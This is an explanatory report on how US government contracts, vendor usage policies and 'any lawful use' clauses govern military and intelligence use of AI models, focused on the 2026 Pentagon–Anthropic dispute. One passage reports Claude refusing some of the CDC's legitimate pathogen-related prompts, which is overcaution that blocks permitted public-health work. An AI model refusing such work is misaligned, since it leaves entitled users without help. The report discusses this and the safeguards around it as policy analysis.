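# Government contract terms for AI as a form of safety regulation

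## How governments buy AI and what a contract can bind

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) much as they buy other software. An agency signs a contract and pays a company for access to a product on stated conditions. For most software those conditions are routine, such as how many people may log in and what happens when the service goes down. They matter more for a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text and able to write, analyze and carry out tasks, because the same model can summarize benefit claims, sift surveillance data or propose targets for an air strike. Where no statute settles which of these jobs an agency may give the model, who may inspect it and who may switch it off, the contract has to settle those questions.

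In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) uses the term "regulation by contract" for setting rules of conduct through agreements with individual vendors instead of through statutes or published regulations. Such rules bind only the parties who signed, which is one reason she thinks they are a poor substitute for law. The contract terms that set these rules fall into four kinds. The first limits what the customer may use the model for. The second gives one side access to the system, or to records of its use, so that it can inspect what the other is doing. The third determines who may stop or change the model once it is running, and the fourth sets penalties for breaking the other three.

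In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) fell out with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon had broken the law by making that declaration.

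How effective a contract term is depends on how the agency gets the model. American agencies have four main routes: a direct contract under the ordinary purchasing rules, a more flexible arrangement called an other transaction agreement, a purchase through the General Services Administration (GSA), and a purchase of another contractor's product that includes the model. A developer may supply agencies through several routes at once. According to the district court, the Pentagon had been using Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, and defense contractors were selling products that included Claude to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and a month later Anthropic and the GSA announced a separate agreement.

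### A direct contract

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US government contracts. Under it, an agency's contracting officer, who has the authority to bind the government, signs the contract with the vendor. The rewritten FAR text in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) says that agencies must acquire commercial software "under licenses customarily provided to the public", provided that the license is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The government should then have only the rights that the license grants. An AI company's usage policy can therefore become part of a federal contract because it comes with the ordinary license. An official who dislikes the policy can reject it by deciding that a license containing it does not meet the government's needs.

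The license is accompanied by a standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), which gives the government some powers that an ordinary customer lacks, but not the power to change the contract on its own. Under most FAR contracts, the contracting officer can order changes to the work, and the contractor must carry them out and settle the price afterwards. The commercial clause allows changes only by written agreement of both sides. The Public Contracting Institute, in *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024), notes that no other changes clause in the FAR leaves the government without that unilateral power. So once an agency has accepted a use limit on these terms, it cannot remove the limit by order and must either negotiate the removal or end the contract.

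Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract, or any part of one, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. The clause gives the vendor no matching right. The vendor must stop work at once and make its subcontractors stop too. The government then pays for the share of the work already done, in proportion to the contract price, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. A vendor 40 percent of the way through a $10 million contract would get $4 million and its winding-down costs, but not the profit it expected on the rest.

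To terminate for cause, the government must point to a default by the vendor. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saw little sign of one in the Anthropic case, where the dispute was about renegotiating existing use restrictions rather than a failure to perform. If the vendor was not in default, the standard clause converts the termination into one for convenience, and the government pays roughly what it would have paid had it terminated for convenience from the start.

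The vendor's remedy is the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. For much of American history, the government could invoke sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody may sue the state without its consent. ACUS's *Contract Disputes Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, traces the Act to a commission that Congress set up in 1969 to improve how the government handled contracts and disputes over them. A vendor files a claim with the contracting officer, and can appeal the officer's decision to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims. Meanwhile, it has to "proceed diligently" with the work because, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the government needs the contractor to keep supporting the mission during the dispute.

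This arrangement is tolerable for ordinary purchases but poorly suited to limits on use. A builder who thinks the government owes it more for concrete loses little by finishing the wall and collecting later. A vendor who discovers that an agency is using its model for something the license forbids would have to keep supplying the model, file a claim and wait, possibly for years. As Tillipman points out, if the vendor wins, the remedy is usually money. The amount may be hard for a board to determine, since the vendor's loss consists of a broken promise and perhaps some damage to its reputation.

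A vendor cannot easily use its software license to escape the duty to keep performing during a dispute. Such licenses often let the seller cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation clause ranks the documents that make up the contract, placing its own disputes paragraph second and software license agreements fourth, so the duty to perform should prevail over a right to suspend. The rewritten text in the Department of Energy's version lets agencies tailor the clause to commercial custom, except for listed paragraphs that implement statutes. That list includes disputes but not changes or termination for convenience, so a vendor with enough leverage could in principle bargain over how the government ends the contract, though not over its own duty to keep working during a dispute.

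The government is rewriting the FAR. Agencies already use the new text under "deviations", which are official permissions to depart from the old text. The formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, when the FAR Council proposed revisions to 20 parts, according to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, a guide on the law firm Wiley's website. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), described the proposals as the first of three releases. The new commercial clause keeps the existing rules on changes, disputes and termination for convenience. It adds a requirement that the government send the vendor a "cure notice" before terminating for cause, unless the fault is late delivery.

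### Other transaction agreements

Congress has defined the other transaction agreement mainly by exclusion, as a transaction "other than a contract, grant, or cooperative agreement" in the U.S. Code section on Pentagon prototypes. NASA got the first authority to use these agreements in 1958. Eleven more agencies have received it since, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), though only the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security may use it for prototypes. Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, the Pentagon's guide to contract types, counts a pilot of commercial technology for defense purposes as a prototype project, so trying out an existing chatbot can qualify. Full production can follow without another competition if the Pentagon held a competition for the pilot, the pilot succeeded, and the original agreement provided for full production.

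A senior official signs for the government. Those listed in the U.S. Code include the directors of two Pentagon innovation agencies and the secretaries of the military departments. The two sides negotiate most of the terms. Fiscal law still applies, but the FAR does not, so its standard clauses on changes, termination and disputes are not automatically included. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply either, because it covers procurement contracts and an other transaction is by definition not one. Tillipman reports that the Pentagon's guide to other transactions allows the parties to copy the Act's procedures into their agreement, but they are not required to.

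This can help or hurt a vendor. A company that negotiates well could secure a right to suspend service when the customer breaks a use limit, which a FAR contract would hardly allow, but one that negotiates badly or in a hurry may end up with a promise and no procedure for enforcing it. It is also unclear which court would hear a dispute. McDowell's *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims* describes disputes over performance under these agreements as a "jurisdictional black hole". It proposes requiring a money-mandating clause, which obliges the government to pay for a breach and so gives the Court of Federal Claims a firm basis for hearing the case. The route for challenging the award itself is somewhat clearer, though it doesn't help a developer that objects to how the customer is using its model. Defense Acquisition University notes that award challenges may arise in the same court,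 and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can review whether an agency should have used a procurement contract instead.

Anthropic's $200 million agreement of July 2025 was an other transaction for a prototype, according to Tillipman. When OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal in February 2026, it called the deal an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" but did not identify the instrument. Outsiders therefore could not tell which remedies, if any, were available for a breach of the terms OpenAI made public.

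### Buying through the GSA

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates an agreement once, and other agencies place orders under it. Under the rewritten text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), agencies must look first to existing government-wide contracts when these meet their needs. Anthropic's August 2025 agreement with the GSA was meant to make Claude Gov, its line of models for national security users, available to all three branches of government.

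An order under one of the GSA's standing contracts is still a FAR purchase, so the government can terminate it for convenience and the Contract Disputes Act applies. But the GSA sets the terms, and an agency that places an order inherits them. They include the vendor's license as amended by the GSA. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) also replaces three parts of the ordinary commercial clause, including the one that sets the order of precedence among the contract documents, and adds a new paragraph.

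This concentration also means that a single buyer can close a channel to many agencies without any of them having to cancel a contract. On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the GSA announced that it would suspend every Anthropic model at once on USAi, its platform where agencies can test AI models.

### A model inside another company's product

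On the remaining route, the government may have no agreement with the AI developer. The government signs with a prime contractor, which builds the developer's model into its own software. The developer's terms are in a separate commercial agreement with the prime contractor. If something goes wrong, the developer can complain to the prime contractor, but as a subcontractor it generally cannot bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act in its own name.

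Government lawyers have long been able to reach subcontractors through flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to put a government clause into its subcontracts and the subcontractors to put it into theirs. Mayer Brown describes a typical case, the FAR clause on banned suppliers, which requires a contractor to check a federal website for new bans at least every three months and report any affected product within three business days. The same duties pass to subcontractors at every tier. Flow-down passes the government's terms down to suppliers, so a developer's limits on how its AI is used reach the agency only if the prime contractor chooses to write them into its own contract with the government and the government agrees.

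Claude's military deployment shows how a developer's usage policy can lose force when the government gets the model through another company. The data company Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon runs on classified networks, and Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the model was generating proposed targets during the campaign in Iran. The platform partners through which the Pentagon used Claude had agreed to a usage policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If an officer asks such a system for something the policy forbids, the officer is not breaking an agreement he or she signed. The partner did agree to the policy, but it also owes working software to the Pentagon, its paying customer. Anthropic would probably never find out about the request, and if it did, its dispute would be with the partner. The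 district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

Even asking a question is awkward in this arrangement. In the memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify its action against Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations, although, he wrote, the terms of "their existing contract with our Prime contractor" clearly permitted it. He later explained that he was referring to a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor supporting the operation. The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. The remark became part of the case for treating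 Anthropic as a security risk, even though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic had no objection.

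## Acceptable-use clauses written by AI companies

Most large AI developers publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the product, from writing malware to designing weapons. The policy binds a government only when a contract includes it, and the contract's version may differ a good deal from the public one. For example, the Pentagon's platform partners accepted a special version of Anthropic's public policy.

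### From a web page to an obligation

An AI developer publishes its acceptable-use policy and states whom it covers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller and people using other companies' software that contains Claude. It therefore covers an officer using a defense contractor's system that contains Claude, whether or not any contract binds the officer to the policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, contrasts these policies with model cards, the information sheets that developers publish alongside their models. A model card may list uses that the developer considers out of scope, but it is not an enforceable contract and licenses generally do not mention it, so a customer who ignores the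 list does not breach a contract.

The policy then becomes part of the contract through the vendor's license in a direct purchase, or through the platform operator's terms when an agency buys on a platform. Databricks, a data company whose customers can use OpenAI's models, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on October 3, 2025. OpenAI has revised the policy twice since then. Whether a customer must follow the old copy or the current page depends on how the platform's terms refer to the policy. In a direct federal purchase on the standard commercial terms, where changes need both sides' written agreement, a vendor probably cannot tighten an accepted policy by editing its website.

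Public acceptable-use policies are often too strict for government customers, so developers make exceptions. Anthropic announced its first in June 2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Under its current policy, Anthropic may tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. Readers cannot tell from this which agencies have exceptions, or for what uses.

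Anthropic's staff enforce its acceptable-use terms by monitoring how customers use its products. If they suspect a violation, they may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend, or end its access, without having to prove the violation first. This works well when Anthropic can see what a customer is doing and control its access, but it may be unable to do either when a military customer runs the model on a classified network.

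### Claude's limits inside the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Second, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The third layer is the usage policy, which is the only one that depends on customers doing what they agreed to do.

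Claude Gov lacked most of the second layer. Its one monitoring safeguard gave prompts a risk score but could not block requests or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon's partners to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In 2024 Anthropic had kept its ban on malicious cyber operations for every agency, so the permitted uses had widened considerably in a year and a half.

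The two bans that Anthropic later refused to give up, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, remained in force throughout. The district court found that only the contract backed them. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency finished an 18-month vetting of Anthropic and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them.

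Anthropic's public policy is a poor guide to what a military customer may do. It currently forbids the public to build or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and bans tracking people for battlefield management. Yet Claude was reportedly proposing targets in Iran within Palantir's Maven system. If a human officer approved each strike, this use would break the public policy but perhaps not the Pentagon's version, whose remaining weapons ban covered autonomous killing.

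A restriction can also block work it was not meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of a government version, and the model refused some of its prompts. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but safeguards built for the general public may not distinguish its scientists from people with worse intentions. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, and later told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved". Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in their briefs. The district court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

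The CDC's trouble came from the technical safeguards, since a usage policy alone cannot block a prompt. The case complicates the argument that vendors should back their contracts with stronger controls. A filter that could stop a forbidden military use would also stop some legitimate ones, and a commander could not wait mid-operation while the vendor and the agency resolved the problem. Anthropic now lets some life-science and cybersecurity customers apply for adjusted safeguards, but this helps only users who know in advance that they will need them.

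### How other developers' terms have changed

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI removed the phrase in a rewrite that the company said would make the policy clearer. The new version still banned developing or using weapons. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower wording left room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons development. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that day's change as clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military.

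OpenAI has since moved to something like a permit system. By October 2025 it barred national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", and the version in force since November 20, 2026 adds law enforcement. The criteria for approval come from principles released in July with OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. Targeting gets "heightened scrutiny" rather than a ban, and OpenAI does not insist that a person approve every action a system takes. An approved military customer might therefore use a model to help choose targets, even though the weapons ban binds members of the public using the same model.

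Small differences in wording can change what these clauses allow. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out that OpenAI's restriction on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" might allow legal monitoring. The current text is stricter because it forbids monitoring people's private information without *their* authorization, although OpenAI can still grant an exception.

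Google's best-known limit on AI applied to the company's own conduct, not its customers'. In the AI principles it first published in 2018, Google pledged not to pursue certain applications, which the digital rights group EFF lists as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google removed the pledges on February 4, 2025, a change covered in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that the technology had spread everywhere, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. Google's *Our AI Principles* now promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law, but doesn't list applications the company will not build. The removal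 changed no customer's contractual rights, but employees and critics lost a plain public promise they could cite when challenging the company.

The terms that do bind Google's customers contain little about military use. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no military clause. Google's general cloud policy mentions weapons only in the rules for its Maps platform. Those rules forbid customers to assist in using weapons only where that use would, or probably would, violate the law.

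Meta has kept its written ban on military use of its Llama models but has announced exceptions to it. It releases the models as files that anyone can download and run. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the ban. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, offered Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the offer as an exception to the policy and named Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the contractors. Meta extended access again in September 2025, in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

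| Company | Public rule on weapons and military use | Public rule on surveillance | Route to an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing weapons and operating targeting software | Bans tracking people without their consent | Tailored contract, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate |
| OpenAI | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons | Bans monitoring private information without the person's authorization | Case-by-case approval for one partner and one use |
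| Google | Bans facilitating violence; no military clause | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Google's view that public benefits substantially outweigh harms |
| Meta (Llama) | Bans military and warfare uses | Bans espionage | Company announcements in 2024 and 2025 |

When OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, The Intercept noted that Microsoft, a major defense contractor, resells OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's limits therefore apply to Microsoft's government customers only if Microsoft's own contracts include them.

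### What happens when a customer breaks the rules

Meta can act on a violation of the Llama policy only after someone notices it, and it asks people to report violations by email. In June 2024 Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built from Llama 2 for military question-answering. They expected it to help with intelligence analysis and command decisions. According to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, the story broke when Reuters reported on the paper on November 1, more than four months later. The evidence was public only because the users had published it themselves, and Meta would have had nothing to find if a military had kept such work secret. Meta also had no way to take back files that the researchers had already downloaded.

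A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce its usage policies better, because it can check requests as they arrive. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* makes this point in criticizing other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The criticism applies to Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic could not read. But OpenAI accepts that its own visibility into highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". It wants government oversight officials to do much of the monitoring, with audit logs and automated misuse detection where the risk is high enough.

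Someone has to decide whether a use breached the policy. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to sort a foreign intelligence database that happens to contain messages from a hundred thousand Americans. Anthropic might call that mass surveillance, and the agency might call it foreign intelligence analysis, which the same policy permits. With an ordinary commercial customer, Anthropic decides in practice because it controls the account. Under a standard federal contract, the customer's own contracting officer rules first.

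Even a vendor that is sure an agency has broken the terms has few good remedies. Warnings and slower service do little if the agency believes it is acting lawfully. Ending the contract is more drastic, but Tillipman objects that it withdraws the technology altogether without governing how the customer uses it, and that by then the forbidden use has already happened. It may also be impossible, and she cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. If the vendor has no access to the deployed model, as with Claude Gov, ending the contract does not by itself shut the model down.

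### Whether a vendor should set limits at all

Amodei defended Anthropic's limits mainly by arguing that a developer knows its product. In an email to the Pentagon on January 15, 2026, he wrote that the proposals came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise in its own operations. Language models make mistaken judgments, which become more dangerous when the model acts with little supervision. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

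The Pentagon has some independent knowledge of how Claude performs. According to the district court, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Still, the company that trained a model has probably seen it fail in more ways than any single customer has, and a seller's warning deserves some weight when it goes against the seller's commercial interest.

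The argument from expertise is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic raised a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address", and a more reliable model would make that problem worse. This second argument is about what the law should forbid. It may well be right, but engineers have no special authority on that question.

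Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth argued against such limits, saying that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because it would have involved a company employee in a military decision. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Limits that both sides agree on before signing are easier to defend, because the government can read them and buy from another company if it dislikes them.

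OpenAI concedes much of the democratic objection to companies writing these clauses. It states in its principles that "OpenAI is not elected", and it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But it reserves the right to review and approve each national security use, which in practice is much like the power Anthropic claimed.

The history of these policies supports the democratic objection better than Hegseth's rhetoric did. OpenAI dropped its military ban by rewriting a web page, and Google announced the end of its weapons pledge in a blog post. If a company can loosen a limit whenever a contract looks attractive, the limit protects the public only as long as the company wants it to. Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he expected at least one rival, which he assumed would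 be Elon Musk's xAI, to tell the government in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." Hegseth had used competition as leverage on Anthropic in February, when he told its leaders that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If he was right about the other vendors, Anthropic's refusal would mostly have changed which company's model the Pentagon used.

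## "Any lawful use" clauses and who decides what is allowed

On January 9, 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) in which he ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever restrictions the vendor would otherwise impose. Hegseth had therefore already turned his objection to vendors' limits into a purchasing rule when he told Anthropic's leaders in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

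### Hegseth's order and the July deadline

Most of Hegseth's stated reasons concern speed. He called military AI a race, wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend). His order on lawful use comes in a paragraph about what "responsible AI" should mean, where he wrote that the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" and must use models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He did not discuss whether a vendor might have a technical reason for a limit.

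The order binds Pentagon officials but does not by itself change any existing agreement. Under the standard commercial terms, the government needs the vendor's consent to add a clause. As written, the order also leaves out other transaction agreements, the kind Anthropic had signed, because it covers any "contract through which AI services are procured" and the law defines these agreements as something other than contracts. The Pentagon still demanded the same language from Anthropic.

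The Pentagon has apparently never published the clause. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026), a law-firm blog post, noted in February that the language was not yet public, and no standard defense clause seems to have appeared since the deadline. On October 20 the Pentagon issued contract language for the other half of Hegseth's paragraph. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that contracting staff can adapt to find out whether a language model meets the administration's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but it mentions no lawful-use wording.

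The missing text matters because federal law generally requires agencies to publish a new procurement clause for comment if it will significantly affect contractors. While the Pentagon settles the wording with each vendor separately, outsiders cannot check whether "any lawful use" means the same thing in each agreement. The civilian side has been more open, with the GSA publishing a draft that claimed a license "for any lawful Government purpose" and later pulling back from it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

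President Trump made it riskier for companies to refuse these terms on June 5, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, their contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

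The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* treats this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads it much the same way. The text is narrower. Under Trump's policy, no company may have "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system the military depends on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A ban that exists only on paper, like Anthropic's, arguably gives the company no such capability, but few contracting officers would want to defend that distinction to the White House.

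### What "lawful" covers in weapons

The law of war applies to an attack whether a person or a program picked the target. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. But no treaty or US statute forbids a weapon merely because it can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The main American rules for such weapons come from Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

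The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It sets no fixed minimum, so "appropriate" might mean approving each target in one case and only deciding where and when to switch the weapon on in another. The weapon must also have performed reliably and effectively under realistic conditions, according to a department summary. Senior officials normally review weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, once before development starts and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship.

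A weapon that meets these conditions can go ahead. When the 2023 version of the directive came out, an official stressed that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

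Much of what a language model does for a military probably falls outside the directive, which does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is arguably not a weapon system, even if the officer approves forty of its suggestions in an hour. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to a basic disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The same disagreement would complicate a vendor's ban. Even if Anthropic had won its clause on "lethal autonomous warfare", it could have spent years arguing with the Pentagon about whether those forty approvals counted as human control.

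Because the directive is policy and not statute, the officials it restrains can change it. The secretary or deputy secretary can reissue it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a change, but not to get its approval. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", under the office of Under Secretary Emil Michael, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that authority covers the directive, although there is no public sign that the board has used it that way.

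In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. Crowell & Moring thought the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon has apparently not published the update.

Congress could make the human-judgment rule a law that the Pentagon cannot change on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the rule in a draft of the 2027 defense bill that it finished marking up on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If that text becomes law, a use will have to follow the rule to qualify as lawful under an "any lawful use" clause. Without it, a use can violate the Pentagon's directive and still be legal, and a vendor that has signed the clause has no contractual ground to object. This fits the Pentagon's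 position, as Inside Government Contracts understood it, that no usage limits should apply beyond those in statutes.

### What "lawful" covers in surveillance

Far more law covers surveillance of Americans, but most of it regulates how the government obtains information rather than what the government does with information it already has.

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the government generally needs a warrant to read a private email or listen to a call. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand over to a business, such as bank statements or the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it made an exception, requiring police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company.

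The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone there, an agency must usually persuade a special court that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 of the act, which Congress added in 2008 and must periodically renew, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual order for each target. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners are stored in the same databases, and agencies have searched for them without a warrant. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal court in New York held that such searches generally require a warrant.

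President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 governs most of the intelligence collection that FISA does not cover, mainly abroad. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans for authorized purposes, under procedures that the attorney general approves, and to collect publicly available information. The Pentagon's procedures treat data that the public can buy as publicly available. A president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

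Data brokers sell location histories from phone apps and records of which websites people visit. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. *Carpenter* was about records that the government had demanded from a company, and the Court did not address purchases. In a letter released in January 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic, though not the content. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying much of this data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

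| Data about Americans | Can an agency analyze it in bulk without a warrant? | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and websites | Yes, for an authorized purpose | Executive Order 12333 procedures; Privacy Act |
| Location and browsing data from brokers | Yes, in the agencies' view; *Carpenter* left the question open | Executive Order 12333 procedures; Privacy Act |
| Messages caught in foreign collection | In part; courts disagree about searches for Americans | FISA and court-approved procedures |
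| Phone records that the government demands from companies in bulk | No, since Congress ended the practice in 2015 | USA FREEDOM Act |
| Content of domestic calls and emails | No | Fourth Amendment and FISA |

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a year of location data for every phone in a city. A model could match each phone to the address where it spends the night, find the owner's name in public records, go through the owner's public posts and write a profile of every resident. The agency would need an authorized purpose, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts government files on how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But on the agencies' reading of the law, none of these steps requires a warrant. Before language models, this work would have required a huge number of analysts, and the expense protected people in a way that no statute did.

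Trump's June memorandum bars the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but does not restrict surveillance that is already authorized and legal. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

### The negotiations with Anthropic

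The dispute grew out of talks that the Pentagon and Anthropic began in fall 2025 about expanding the use of Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring leading AI models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military personnel. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked for a provision that would let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From December 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language on the two bans that Anthropic would not give up.

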